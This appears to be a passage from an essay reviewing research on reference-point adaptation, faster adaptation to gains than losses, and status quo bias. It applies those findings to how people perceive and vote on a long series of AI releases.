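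The table applies this to the earlier example of AI releases that each add 5 points, with one period per release. It shows how far the newest system is above the reference point.

| Adaptation rate | After 1 release (total change 5) | After 12 releases (total change 60) | After 100 releases (total change 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed baseline) | 5 | 60 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 35.9 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 23.3 | 25 |
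| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (moving baseline) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With any adaptation rate above zero, a person eventually responds to the speed of change, not its total size. For someone with a rate of 0.2, if each release added 5 points, the hundredth would look hardly more impressive than the twelfth, even though the total change would have grown from 60 points to 500. If releases then began to add 10 points each, the gap this person sees would grow from 25 points to 50, and they would notice the acceleration.

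The rule is a simplification, and this result depends on the first value losing all its weight in the end. Suppose a share w of the reference point stays at the first value and only the rest adapts. The gap then approaches

w × total change + (1 − w) × s/a

which grows for as long as the change continues. Even a small w makes a difference. With w at 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 0.2, the gap after 100 releases is 72.5 instead of 25.

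With Baucells and colleagues' weights, people would see much more of the change. If the first value gets half the weight, the latest gets 30% and those in between share 20%, a steady rise from 0 to 60 would put the reference point at 24. That leaves a gap of 36, or 60% of the total change. A steady rise from 0 to 500 would leave a gap of 300, which is also 60%.

The weight on the first price shrinks as the series gets longer. The formula that Baucells and colleagues fitted to their data gives it 57% in a series of three prices and 46% in a series of ten. Extending the formula to 100 prices, far more than they tested, gives about 29%, which is still enough to keep the gap growing.

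So whether a long change can go unnoticed depends heavily on w, and there is little evidence about it. The Mannheim students gave the first price a lot of weight when they could see it on a graph. Xu's customers had no graph, and old prices influenced them less over time. Perhaps the first value keeps its influence only while something reminds people of it, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

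### Separating the start from the present

An experiment registered in 2025 could help show which past state people compare with. *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence* (Wang, 2025) describes a planned investment game for 500 people, who would keep the money they had at the end. Each would start with a random sum of about $11 to $12 and play 50 rounds, choosing each time between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option would have a 49% chance of paying 45 cents more than the safe one, and would otherwise pay 43 cents less. Random shocks would also raise or lower both options together, so that current earnings gradually drifted away from starting earnings.

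If people compare payoffs with their starting earnings, adding 50 cents to both shouldn't change how often they take the risk, because the difference stays the same. If they compare payoffs with their current earnings, the same should be true when those two rise by equal amounts. Because the shocks are random, Wang can test each possible reference point without confusing its effect with that of a person's earlier choices.

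Half the participants would see their original sum labelled "Starting Earnings" throughout the game. For the other half, an imaginary index fund would change the on-screen balance between rounds, and the label would move to the balance carried over from the previous round. The possible payoffs would follow the same pattern in both groups. According to the analysis plan, this design should help identify when reference points update.

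The registry entry lists no results. The starting sum stays on the screen, as it did in Mannheim, so the experiment can show whether people use a starting point they can see, but not whether they would remember one that was no longer shown.

### Comparisons as information

All of this assumes that people react to a comparison because they feel gains and losses. Graeber and Enke (2026) propose in *Comparisons* that people often use comparisons as clues because they aren't sure what to decide.

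Suppose a worker is offered a dull job at $20 an hour and doesn't know how many hours to accept. She hears that a friend accepted 10 hours at the same wage, which suggests that 10 is reasonable. If the friend had accepted 15 hours, she would probably accept more herself. But if the friend had needed $40 an hour to accept 10 hours, the job is probably worse than it sounds, and she would accept fewer.

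Graeber and Enke call the friend's hours an output comparator, because the worker has to choose her own hours. They call the friend's wage an input comparator, because she takes her own wage as given. They predict that people move their decisions towards output comparators and in the opposite direction from input comparators.

In the main experiment, participants named the lowest pay they would accept for a task, such as transcribing 1,200 Greek letters. They also saw how much work another participant had been offered and what pay that person had asked for. Each extra dollar the other person had asked for raised the participant's demand by about 32 cents. Participants asked for less when the other person had been offered more work. The same pattern appeared when people estimated the chance that a patient had a disease. That problem has a correct answer, and it is hard to see why anyone would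 feel a gain or loss from giving a higher number than a stranger.

If comparisons serve as information, people should rely on them less once they know their own preferences. Graeber and Enke asked some participants to think through what they would charge for up to 13 different workloads before making their real decisions. This reduced the effect of the input comparator by 46% and of the output comparator by 41%, and made people 55% more responsive to the work they had been offered. In another version, participants learned that the comparison numbers were random and meaningless. The effect of the input comparator fell by 69% and that of the output comparator by 33%, but neither disappeared, so people also use comparisons they have been told are meaningless.

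Graeber and Enke then classified 102 earlier papers from ten economics journals and found that 101 fitted their prediction. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because they left out papers that found no significant effect and decided for themselves what counted as an input or an output. The classification also tests only the direction of the effect, not the reason for it. Still, the pattern wasn't obvious in advance. When Graeber and Enke asked 105 social scientists to predict the results of their experiments, only about 20% of the predictions for input comparators were right.

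Graeber and Enke accept that people may also have real preferences about gains and losses, so their results don't refute prospect theory, but the results make some of the evidence for it ambiguous. One of their experiments set expectations much as Abeler and colleagues did with their envelopes, and its results are consistent with participants taking the experimenter's numbers as a hint.

Some of what looks like adaptation may therefore be learning. A customer who was thrilled by an AI system's first 5-point gain but was indifferent to the tenth may have become harder to please. She may also have learned how little 5 points help with her work, in which case her new judgment is better than her old one. More thought or better information should change her reaction more if she was using earlier releases as a guide than if her tastes have shifted. Graeber and Enke studied short online tasks rather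 than long series of changes, so how much of real adaptation is learning remains unknown.

The distinction between inputs and outputs also matters for anyone who makes the same kind of judgment repeatedly. One paper that Graeber and Enke classified found that interviewers rated a candidate lower if the previous candidate had been strong. Another found that emergency doctors were more likely to admit a patient if they had admitted the one before. By analogy, a reviewer who assesses a series of AI systems could make both errors. A system would look safer if the previous one had been risky, and the reviewer would be more inclined to approve it if they had approved the previous one.

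## Faster adaptation after gains than after losses

The updating rule in the previous section has a single adaptation rate, so the reference point follows a fall as quickly as a rise. Several experiments suggest that people adapt faster to gains than to losses. If they do, a steady improvement should seem normal sooner than a steady decline of the same size.

The speed of adaptation also affects what people do next. Suppose an investor buys a share at $30, sees it fall to $20, and expects it to move $5 up or down with equal probability. If she still measures from $30, prospect theory predicts that she will hold on, because recovering $5 would please her more than losing another $5 would hurt. If she has adapted to $20, she sees the same gamble as an even chance of gaining or losing $5, and loss aversion leads her to sell.

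### Two questions about a $30 share

In *Reference Point Adaptation* (2007; journal version 2008), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues asked finance students at Ohio State University to imagine they had bought a share for $30 two months ago. One group of 138 read that they had been delighted to find it trading at $36 last month, and named the price that would make them just as happy today. Another 141 read that the share had dropped to $24, and named the price that would make them just as sad.

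A student who still measured from $30 would answer $36, which is still $6 above her reference point. A student who now thought of $36 as normal would need another rise of $6, to $42. The average answer was $40.24. Arkes and colleagues assumed that equal happiness requires an equal distance from the reference point R, so

40.24 − R = 36 − 30

which puts R at $34.24. The reference point had therefore moved up by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. In the other group the average answer was $21.49, which puts R at $27.49. It had moved down by only $2.51, or 42% of the loss.

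This method requires only that the value function keep its shape when the reference point moves, so it needs no estimate of loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

The researchers then changed the story so that the students sold the share after the first price change and later bought it back at the same price. They expected this to speed up adaptation because of what the economist Richard Thaler called mental accounting, in which people sort gains and losses into separate mental accounts. Selling should close the old account, and buying again should open a new one that starts from the new price. The average answers moved to $41.84 and $20.93, so the reference point shifted further in both directions.

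In a third version, the students held two shares, one that had risen by $6 and one that had fallen by $6. Only 47 people answered these questions, but the asymmetry was still there.

| Version | Shift after a $6 gain | Shift after a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | $4.24 | $2.51 |
| Share sold and bought back | $5.84 | $3.07 |
| Two-share portfolio | $3.82 | $1.55 |
| Paid trading | $5.75 | $5.13 |
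| Paid trading, share sold and bought back | $6.10 | $5.55 |

### Trading for money

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which 100 students traded for real money. Each student learned that she had bought a share at $20 and that it had since risen to $26 or fallen to $14. A coin flip would move the price another $4 up or down. Before the flip, she named the lowest price she would accept for the share. The experimenters drew a random price between the two possible outcomes and bought the share if the draw was at least as high as her minimum. Otherwise she kept the share through the flip. Under these rules, her best strategy was to name the price at which she was indifferent between selling and keeping the share.

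The student's minimum price depends on her attitude to risk, so it can be used to estimate her reference point. If she still measures from $20, the $26 share offers either a large gain or a small one, but if she has adapted to $26, it offers either a gain or a loss, and she should be keener to sell. Arkes and colleagues used prospect theory's formula to calculate the reference point implied by each answer. On average, it shifted by $5.75 after a gain and $5.13 after a loss. Selling the share and buying it back 10 to 25 minutes later added about 39 cents to the shift.

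Both methods show an asymmetry, but it is much smaller in the paid experiment. Students there seem to have adapted almost completely to losses, whereas those answering hypothetical questions appear to have adapted less than halfway.

### China, Korea and the United States

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, repeated the work with students in three countries. In the hypothetical questions, the 81 Americans shifted their reference points by $3.63 after a gain and $2.56 after a loss. The 168 Chinese and Korean students, whom the researchers combined because their answers were similar, shifted theirs by $6.15 and $4.21. The Chinese questions used the same numbers in yuan, and the Korean ones used 1,000 won for each dollar, but the researchers reported everything in dollars. Both groups adapted faster after gains, and the Asian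 students adapted more overall.

The paid experiment recruited 386 students, 244 of whom gave usable answers for all four of their shares. The average shifts were as follows.

| | Gain | Loss | Gain, after forced sale | Loss, after forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $6.62 | $4.92 | $6.77 | $5.06 |
| China and Korea | $6.65 | $5.54 | $6.41 | $5.10 |

Making the students sell and buy back increased adaptation slightly among the Americans, as before, but reduced it among the Chinese and Koreans. Arkes and colleagues suggest that the sale drew attention to the price change, and that people who expected their luck to turn interpreted the change differently. They cite earlier research in which Chinese students were more likely than Americans to predict that a trend would reverse. Someone who expects a loss to follow a gain has reason not to get used to the gain.

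That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure expectations in the trading experiment. The effects are also small, between 14 and 44 cents on a change of $6. The abstract of the journal version, *A cross-cultural study of reference point adaptation* (2010), is more cautious. It reports that Americans adapted more than Asians after the forced sale, but not that the sale made Asians adapt less.

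The asymmetry was larger among the Asian students in the questionnaire but larger among the Americans in the paid experiment, and neither difference was clearly significant.

### Separate gains and combined losses

Arkes and colleagues think people adapt faster to gains because doing so makes them feel better. In their example, the same $20 share as in the paid experiment has risen to $26, and its owner will have to sell it at either $30 or $22, with equal probability.

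If she keeps measuring from $20, she will gain either $10 or $2. With the usual exponent of 0.88, the average value is about 4.71. If she moves her reference point to $22, she counts a $2 gain now and will later gain either another $8 or nothing, for an average total value of about 4.96. Two separate gains are worth more than one combined gain because each starts from the steep part of the value curve.

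After a loss, by contrast, the owner does better to leave her reference point alone. Suppose the share has fallen to $14 and she will have to sell at $18 or $10. If she keeps measuring from $20, her score is about −10.60. If she accepts a loss of $2 now and moves her reference point to $18, it is about −11.15. Measuring from $20 gives the better score because any further loss falls on the flatter part of the curve. Closing an account at a loss is also unpleasant in itself, while closing one at a gain is satisfying. This reluctance to accept a loss could explain why people like the bettor at the racetrack keep risking money after they have lost.

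The account correctly predicts the direction of adaptation but not the amount. Arkes and colleagues calculate that the best reference point in the example is $22 after the gain and $20 after the loss, so people should shift by $2 after the gain and not at all after the loss. In the experiments, they shifted much further. Moving to $26 would give the owner a score of only about 2.72, well below what she would get by not adapting at all. Arkes and colleagues concede that a "sense of reality" must pull people towards the current price. If so, most of the adaptation they measured has nothing to do with feeling better, and their theory explains only the difference between gains and losses.

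Attention may also explain the asymmetry. According to CXO Advisory's *Reference Price Adjustments for Winners and Losers*, Grant, Xie and Soman found the same pattern in four experiments with 60 to 95 students. They argue that investors with a gain think about when to sell, so they follow the price closely, while those with a loss want to break even, so they hold on and keep the purchase price in mind. Participants also remembered the price history of winning shares more accurately. On this account, people adapt more slowly to losses because they follow the price less closely, not because adapting would hurt.

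### Problems with the measurements

Much of the asymmetry could come from a weakness in the hypothetical questions. Investors often think in percentages, and a move from $30 to $36 is a 20% gain. A student who had fully adapted to $36 and wanted another 20% gain would answer $43.20, while one who had fully adapted to $24 and imagined another 20% loss would answer $19.20. Arkes and colleagues' subtraction would give shifts of $7.20 and $4.80, even though both students had moved their reference point by $6.

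If the students thought in percentages, the basic answers imply that they adapted to 59% of the gain and 52% of the loss, instead of 71% and 42%. On the same assumption, the asymmetry reverses slightly in the three-country questionnaire but remains in the version with a sale and in the small portfolio version. Nobody knows how many students thought this way, but thinking in percentages would also explain why the Asian students appeared to adapt by $6.15 to a gain of $6.

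The paid results have a different problem, because the researchers had to assume how curved the value function is to work out a reference point from an asking price. With the usual exponent of 0.88 and a loss aversion of 2.25, a student whose reference point was still $20 would ask about $25.82 for the $26 share, and one who had fully adapted would ask about $25.07. Complete adaptation therefore lowers the asking price by only 75 cents. Students could reasonably name any price between $22 and $30, but no reference point can explain an answer below about $24.27 or above about $26.36.

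Arkes and colleagues therefore used an exponent of 0.2 in the first study, which let them find a solution for nearly every answer. In the three-country study they measured average exponents of 0.84 for Americans and 0.97 for Asians. But with those values they could find solutions for only 20–30% of the answers, so they used 0.5. They tried many other combinations and found the asymmetry every time, though the share of answers they could solve fell from over 90% to under 10% as the exponent rose from 0.2 to 0.9.

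That is less reassuring than it sounds, because with an exponent of 0.2 the value function bends so sharply at the reference point that the solution is almost always within about 5 cents of the asking price. The reported shifts of $5.75 and $5.13 therefore mostly restate the students' average asking prices, which were about $25.75 for the winning share and $14.87 for the losing one. With the usual exponent, someone who hadn't adapted at all would ask for close to $25.75.

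The asymmetry could also come from a general tendency to ask too much. A higher asking price makes the reference point look higher, which increases the apparent shift after a gain and reduces it after a loss. If every student had asked 31 cents less for each share, both shifts would have been $5.44. The mug experiments showed that sellers often ask for more than buyers would pay. But Arkes and colleagues explained to students why they should name their true price, and most of those surveyed said they had. Those who said they hadn't showed no clear pattern of asking too much or too little.

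The same bias might explain why some shifts in the three-country study exceeded $6. Taken literally, a shift of $6.65 means that a student whose share rose from $20 to $26 had a new reference point of $26.65, a price the share had never reached. She may have expected the price to keep rising, but more likely the method isn't precise enough to tell complete adaptation from slightly more or less.

Arkes and colleagues tried to rule out expectations as the cause by having students watch a coin flip decide each price change in another version of the questions. The asymmetry remained, with average shifts of $6.38 after gains and $5.49 after losses. But only 81 people took part, the calculation again used an exponent of 0.2, and selling and buying back made no difference this time.

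### Evidence from other experiments

The Mannheim study of share prices avoids most of these problems because Baucells and colleagues asked students directly for their neutral price. In the control condition, where a share stayed at €200 throughout, the average neutral price was €202.22. It was €208.33 when the share rose to €250 and came back to €200, and €198.07 when the share fell to €150 and came back. The temporary rise thus raised the reference point by €6.11, and the temporary fall lowered it by €4.15.

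This is independent support for the asymmetry, and a tendency to name high prices can't explain it, because that tendency would affect the control too. But the difference is only about €2 after a swing of €50, and it comes from only 55 students. Baucells and colleagues also doubted that the paid selling procedure suited the measurement of reference points, because it encourages people to reason about their answers when the aim is to capture an intuitive feeling.

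Adaptation to losses may also depend on how long the losses last. Arkes and colleagues studied a single price change. In *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?*, an experiment by Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010), people made repeated decisions about a losing investment. Their reference point moved further down as the total loss grew and as they spent longer in a losing position. So even if people adapt slowly after one bad month, they may no longer be judging the investment against its purchase price years later.

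Most of these participants were students. Riley, Summers and Duxbury (2020), in *Capital Gains Overhang with a Dynamic Reference Point*, instead recruited 169 Americans with some trading experience and an average age of 53, and showed them real share prices over periods of up to five years. Their neutral price depended on the purchase price and on the highs and lows along the way, including those of the past 52 weeks. This suggests that experienced investors update their reference points too. The study gives less support to the asymmetry, because lows affected its participants' neutral price, whereas the Mannheim students had paid almost no attention to the lowest price.

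Other research complicates the idea that losses stay visible. Voichek and Novemsky's *Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* reports eight studies, with 4,999 people in total, of contrast effects, in which an outcome feels better or worse because of what people compare it with. In one study, 394 people each received 40 cents and had to bet it on a coin flip. Some knew nobody in the study could get more than 50 cents, while others knew the maximum was $5. Losers rated their pain at 3.93 out of 7 in the first group and 2.77 in the second. Winners were about equally pleased in both groups, at 6.09 and 5.91.

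Voichek and Novemsky argue that people pay more attention to reference points when they judge losses. In one test, 798 people imagined losing $8 and finding $8 while carrying either $10 or $100. In each person's first judgment, the amount they carried affected how they judged the loss more than how they judged the gain. This difference disappeared in the second judgment, presumably because people who had just judged a loss already had the comparison in mind.

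Voichek and Novemsky's results don't contradict those of Arkes and colleagues, who studied how far a reference point moves after a change. Voichek and Novemsky kept the comparison fixed and measured how much it mattered. The two effects can oppose each other, since people whose reference point moves slowly still notice an old loss, but comparing it with a larger one can make it feel minor. A resident who remembers when her river was clean may still be upset about the pollution, but less so after she reads about a river that caught fire. The results also fit poorly with Grant, Xie and Soman's view that investors pay less attention after losses, though following a price and comparing two amounts are different kinds of attention.

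There is reasonable evidence that people adapt somewhat faster to gains than to losses when they judge share prices. The size of the difference is uncertain, and the figures from the paid experiments are weak evidence of how much people adapt.

### The measured rates in a long series

Under the simple updating rule in the previous section, the gap between the current state and the reference point settles at 1/a steps, where a is the adaptation rate. If we treat the shifts in these experiments as adaptation rates, we can roughly estimate how much of a long series would remain visible. For example, dividing $4.24 by $6 gives a rate of 0.71 and a gap of about 1.4 steps.

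| Source of the rates | Rate for gains | Rate for losses | Visible gap, gains | Visible gap, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical questions | 0.71 | 0.42 | 1.4 steps | 2.4 steps |
| The same answers, read as percentages | 0.59 | 0.52 | 1.7 steps | 1.9 steps |
| Paid trading | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.0 steps | 1.2 steps |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how people respond to any real series. Each rate comes from a single change in a share's price. The rates also depend on the length of a period, which was an imaginary month in the questionnaire and a few minutes in the paid experiment. Baucells and colleagues also found that people don't update from one step to the next the way the rule assumes.

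Twelve steps of 5 points each add up to a change of 60 points. Based on the hypothetical answers, a person would see a gain of about 7 points if the steps were improvements and a loss of about 12 if they were setbacks. The person would therefore miss about 48 points of the loss and 53 of the gain, so slower adaptation to losses makes only about 5 more points visible.

The asymmetry matters more once the changes stop. Three periods after a single $6 change, a gain would feel like about 15 cents, while a loss would still feel like $1.18. The asymmetry would also matter more if people adapted more slowly to both gains and losses. If both rates were a tenth as large, the gaps in a very long series would settle at about 14 steps for gains and 24 for losses.

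Remembering the starting value makes a bigger difference than either. Suppose a tenth of the reference point stays at the starting value and the rest adapts at the rates from the hypothetical questions. After 100 steps of 5 points, a person would perceive about 56 points of a 500-point gain and 61 points of a 500-point loss. Without that memory, she would perceive 7 points of the gain and 12 of the loss.

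## Status quo bias

Someone who remembers where a long change began may still not want to go back. Because of status quo bias, she can see that the total change is 60 points and prefer the present state simply because it is the present state.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, suggests recognising status quo bias by asking whether a person would still prefer the option if she learned that it wasn't the status quo. Someone who keeps her old phone because it has the best camera would also pick it in a shop, so her preference is reasoned. If she would have passed it over in the shop, and switching is free and easy, she is probably showing status quo bias.

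Loss aversion is one possible cause of status quo bias. Inertia, or staying with the current option, can have many causes, and an employee who keeps the same pension plan for twenty years may simply like it. A default is what happens if a person doesn't choose, and it may differ from the status quo. With automatic software updates, for example, the default is the new version and the status quo is the old one.

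### The original questionnaire

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one question, some students read that they had inherited money and could put it into any of four investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that moving it would incur insignificant taxes and fees. The table shows how many chose each investment.

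| Investment | Chosen when already held | Chosen when nothing was held | Chosen when another was held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Every investment was most popular when students already held it. The groups were small, and only the result for municipal bonds would be convincing alone. But the same pattern appeared for most options across six questions, on subjects from job offers to car colours. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised it with two equations:

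share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

People are more likely to choose an option when it is the status quo, and the increase is largest for unpopular options. An option that 50% of people choose when there is no status quo rises to 58.5% when it is the status quo, and one that 10% choose rises to about 25%.

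The status quo also influenced choices from a continuous range. Students playing a water commissioner had to divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, they gave it 153,000 on average. When he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. Their average allocation rose by about a quarter of the difference between the previous commissioner's two allocations.

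In another task, students created their own status quo by leasing aircraft for an airline two years in a row. In the version with the clearest results, 62% leased a large fleet when the bad forecast came in the first year, compared with 79% when it came in the second, after they had already chosen a fleet under a good forecast. The effect was not significant in two other versions.

### Health plans and pensions

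Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real decisions. In 1986, Harvard University had 9,185 employees in eight health plans, and usually only 3–4% switched in a year. The rest may have stayed because they liked their plans, not because of bias, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared long-standing members with new ones, who had no current plan to favour.

Blue Cross/Blue Shield was the dominant plan in 1980. Among employees aged 32–41, 33.0% of those who first enrolled before 1980 had it in 1986, compared with 12.4% of new enrollees. Among those aged 52–61, the figures were 50.0% and 24.7%. Long-standing employees would have had to switch about ten times as often for their choices to resemble the newcomers'. Some of them may have had a good reason to stay, such as a doctor they didn't want to leave.

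In 1985, Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a version of its health plan with lower premiums and higher deductibles, and 466 of its members switched to it in the first year. Existing and new employees chose it about equally often. People who ignored unfamiliar plans were willing to accept a modified version of the one they had, which suggests that a series of small changes may meet less resistance than one large change.

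The pension data are weaker evidence. University staff across the United States could divide their contributions between a stock fund and a safer fund, and change the division every year at no cost. Only 28% of those surveyed had ever changed it. But new and longer-standing participants mostly chose similar divisions. Among people in their forties, for example, 50% of new participants and 49% of longer-standing ones split their money equally. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that the comparison can reveal a bias only if newcomers' preferences have changed over time.

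### Replications

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with American participants. The first, with 311 people, used the questions about a highway safety budget and the colour of a new car. The second, with 316, added the questions about the inheritance and a choice between college jobs.

They confirmed the bias for the budget, the investments and the jobs. It was strongest for the budget, where the odds of choosing a division of the money were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the status quo as when another division was. They found little or no bias for car colours, although all four colours had shown it in 1988.

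Xiao and colleagues suggest that most people know which colours they like and can change an order just by telling the dealer. The dealer had also offered the colour only two days earlier, so it was hardly an established choice. The researchers didn't test these explanations. They also only told participants what the status quo was, so the results may not carry over to choices people have made themselves and lived with.

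In later registered work, Yam and Feldman aim to separate status quo bias from default effects. In a 2011 study, Dinner and colleagues asked people to choose between two types of light bulb for a home extension where the builder had already installed one type. Dinner and colleagues called the result a default effect, but Yam and Feldman argue that bulbs already in the fixtures are a status quo. They therefore plan to vary the installed bulb and the preset answer separately. Chambers (2023) accepted their plan in *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* before they had collected any data, and his record includes no results.

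### Why people keep what they have

According to the loss aversion explanation, people see the current option's advantages as potential losses and the alternative's as potential gains, so the current option's advantages weigh more. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought loss aversion explained only part of status quo bias, because they found the bias even in questions that described no gains or losses, such as the one about the safety budget.

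In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) argues that loss aversion isn't needed to explain status quo bias. People need a reason to act, and their preferences are often too vague to give them one. If a mug seems to be worth somewhere between $3 and $7, a price of $5 gives an owner no clear reason to sell and a buyer no clear reason to buy.

Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being able to swap it, with almost no effort, for one minted in the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't predict this, because people don't normally see a loss in exchanging one coin for another just like it. The result shows that people can favor the status quo without loss aversion. But they lose nothing by favoring it when the options are equally good, so the experiment provides little evidence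 about choices in which people have something to lose.

Switching costs are another explanation, and they can make it rational to keep the current option. Moving house is expensive, and even comparing health plans takes time. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude such costs from their questions, but they concede that a student might have assumed there were good reasons for the existing safety budget. This weakens the case that people are irrational, because the budget question produced the strongest bias in the replication.

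People may also keep the status quo to avoid regret, since they tend to feel worse about a bad outcome if they caused it by acting. But regret should matter less when people will never find out how the alternative would have turned out, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that the budget question was such a case. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, differs from status quo bias in its effect when keeping the present state requires action. Someone whose lease is about to expire has to renew it to stay in her home, which status quo bias would make her more likely to do and omission bias less likely.

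In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) compared two of these explanations in a paid experiment with 143 students. The students chose between gambles, first with no status quo and then after receiving one of them. Each gamble depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Some bags held 50 chips of each colour, and others held an unknown mixture.

If students knew the odds for both gambles, or for neither, owning one had no significant effect on their choices. If they knew the odds for only one, owning a gamble made them 10–12 percentage points more likely to choose it, whichever gamble had the known odds. Loss aversion predicts a bias in all four cases. Theories in which people stay put because they can't rank the options predict a bias whenever the odds for either gamble are unknown, including when both are, but the results fit neither explanation.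 Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias depends on how different the options are, which would also explain why Blue Cross/Blue Shield members accepted the cheaper version of their plan.

The bias in this experiment was worth only about 5–6% of a gamble's expected payoff, so a moderately better alternative would have overcome it. No single explanation fits all the evidence, and several causes probably contribute in different situations.

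### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) use a narrower definition, counting a preference for the status quo as biased only if it is irrational. They propose the reversal test to detect such preferences. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the tester asks her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. If she can't, she may have status quo bias.

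Bostrom and Ord use the human lifespan as one example. The US President's Council on Bioethics had worried that much longer lives might be less worthwhile, but said it would not favour shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current lifespan were the best one, so the council needed to argue for its position.

People can often pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease in height can pass by pointing to the cost of the transition or by showing that a change in either direction is too risky. Nebel regards the test as a useful but fallible guide.

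Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to deal with transition costs and risk. Suppose a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would want the therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to put the chemical back. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people are happy to end up with higher intelligence this way, they should have a strong reason to accept the therapy even without the chemical.

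Someone judging a gradual change could fail the reversal test repeatedly. Suppose she opposes any move up or down when AI systems are at level 20, and again at levels 40 and 60. If nothing but the level has changed, she can't be right each time that the current level is best. She could have good reasons each time if something else has changed too, for example if people have reorganised their work around the latest system.

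### The case for keeping existing things

Some philosophers think a preference for what already exists can be justified. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping something valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of her special relation to it, and a superior replacement might have neither kind of value. Someone may not want to swap her grandmother's ring for a finer one. The users who objected when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model may have had similar reasons. Cohen also argues that people should accept some things as given.

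Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. The value of an existing thing can give us a reason to prefer it that we wouldn't have if it didn't exist, even though being the status quo may not itself be a reason. He also argues that critics who think rationality depends only on what a person wants can't easily condemn the bias, because someone can be well informed and still want to keep what she has.

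Sass (2021) replies in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A medieval church might then be worth more than a better-designed new one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a case that shows the limits of Cohen's defence. The West German government had to relocate a small town to make way for a mine, and its planners offered the residents many layouts for the new town. The residents chose one very like the old town's winding layout. Cohen's argument gives them a reason to want to save the old town, but not necessarily to build a copy of it, although they might have a special attachment to the familiar pattern of streets.

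This kind of conservatism also gives little support to a general preference for the present, because it applies only to things of value. Most people are not attached to last year's benchmark score, for example.

### Before and after a change

Status quo bias works against a change before it happens and in its favour afterwards. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations can illustrate this with a hypothetical majority vote on a change. In the table, neutral support is the share of people who would want the change if neither option were the status quo.

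| Neutral support | Support before the change | Support after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 42% | Rejected before, reversed after |
| 45% | 37% | 54% | Rejected before, kept after |
| 55% | 46% | 63% | Rejected before, kept after |
| 70% | 58% | 75% | Approved before, kept after |

If neutral support is between about 40% and 60%, the result depends entirely on whether the vote comes before or after the change. This range comes from students' answers to hypothetical questions, so it shouldn't be used to predict any real vote.

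Suppose twelve AI releases each have neutral support of 45%. If the public voted on each one in advance, it would reject the first and the series would never begin. If a company could release them without asking, the public would vote to keep each one once it was in use. The result would be a ratchet, in which every release goes through and none is reversed. The bias only prevents the reversals. Something else has to cause the releases, such as competition between companies or a rule that allows them unless somebody objects, and without such a cause the bias slows change down.

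The same applies to safety rules. A company may oppose a new testing requirement, then defend it after building procedures around it. Status quo bias can therefore protect either a safeguard or a risky system, depending on which is already in place.

A change may not gain this protection immediately. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with New Coke, which most people had preferred in blind taste tests. Customers objected, and the company brought back the old drink, which soon outsold the new one by three to one. Customers evidently still treated the old drink as the status quo, even after it had been replaced. An unpopular step is therefore more likely to last if people get used to it before anyone has a chance to undo it.

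If people resist a change less when the new option resembles the old one, they probably need less encouragement to accept small changes. The evidence for this is still thin because it comes mainly from one health plan and one experiment with gambles.

### When change is the status quo

When change is routine, "the status quo" can mean either the present state or the present rate of change. Suppose AI systems' scores have risen 5 points every quarter for years. Pausing development would keep scores at their current level but end the growth, while releasing the next system on schedule would continue the growth but raise the level. Two people with the same bias could therefore take opposite sides, and each could accuse the other of wanting to disrupt the status quo.

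Bostrom and Ord's story about the water supply depends on a similar ambiguity. The status quo can mean the current value of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. The two are the same in most experiments, because nothing changes unless the participant changes it. They differ when a company already has a budget, a team and a release date for its next system.

The effect of status quo bias on the ratchet depends on what people take the status quo to be. People who think of it as the present level tend to oppose each new release until it happens, whereas people who think of it as the present rate tend to favour the next release and oppose a pause. Once something else has made releases routine, the bias can therefore make each further release easier.

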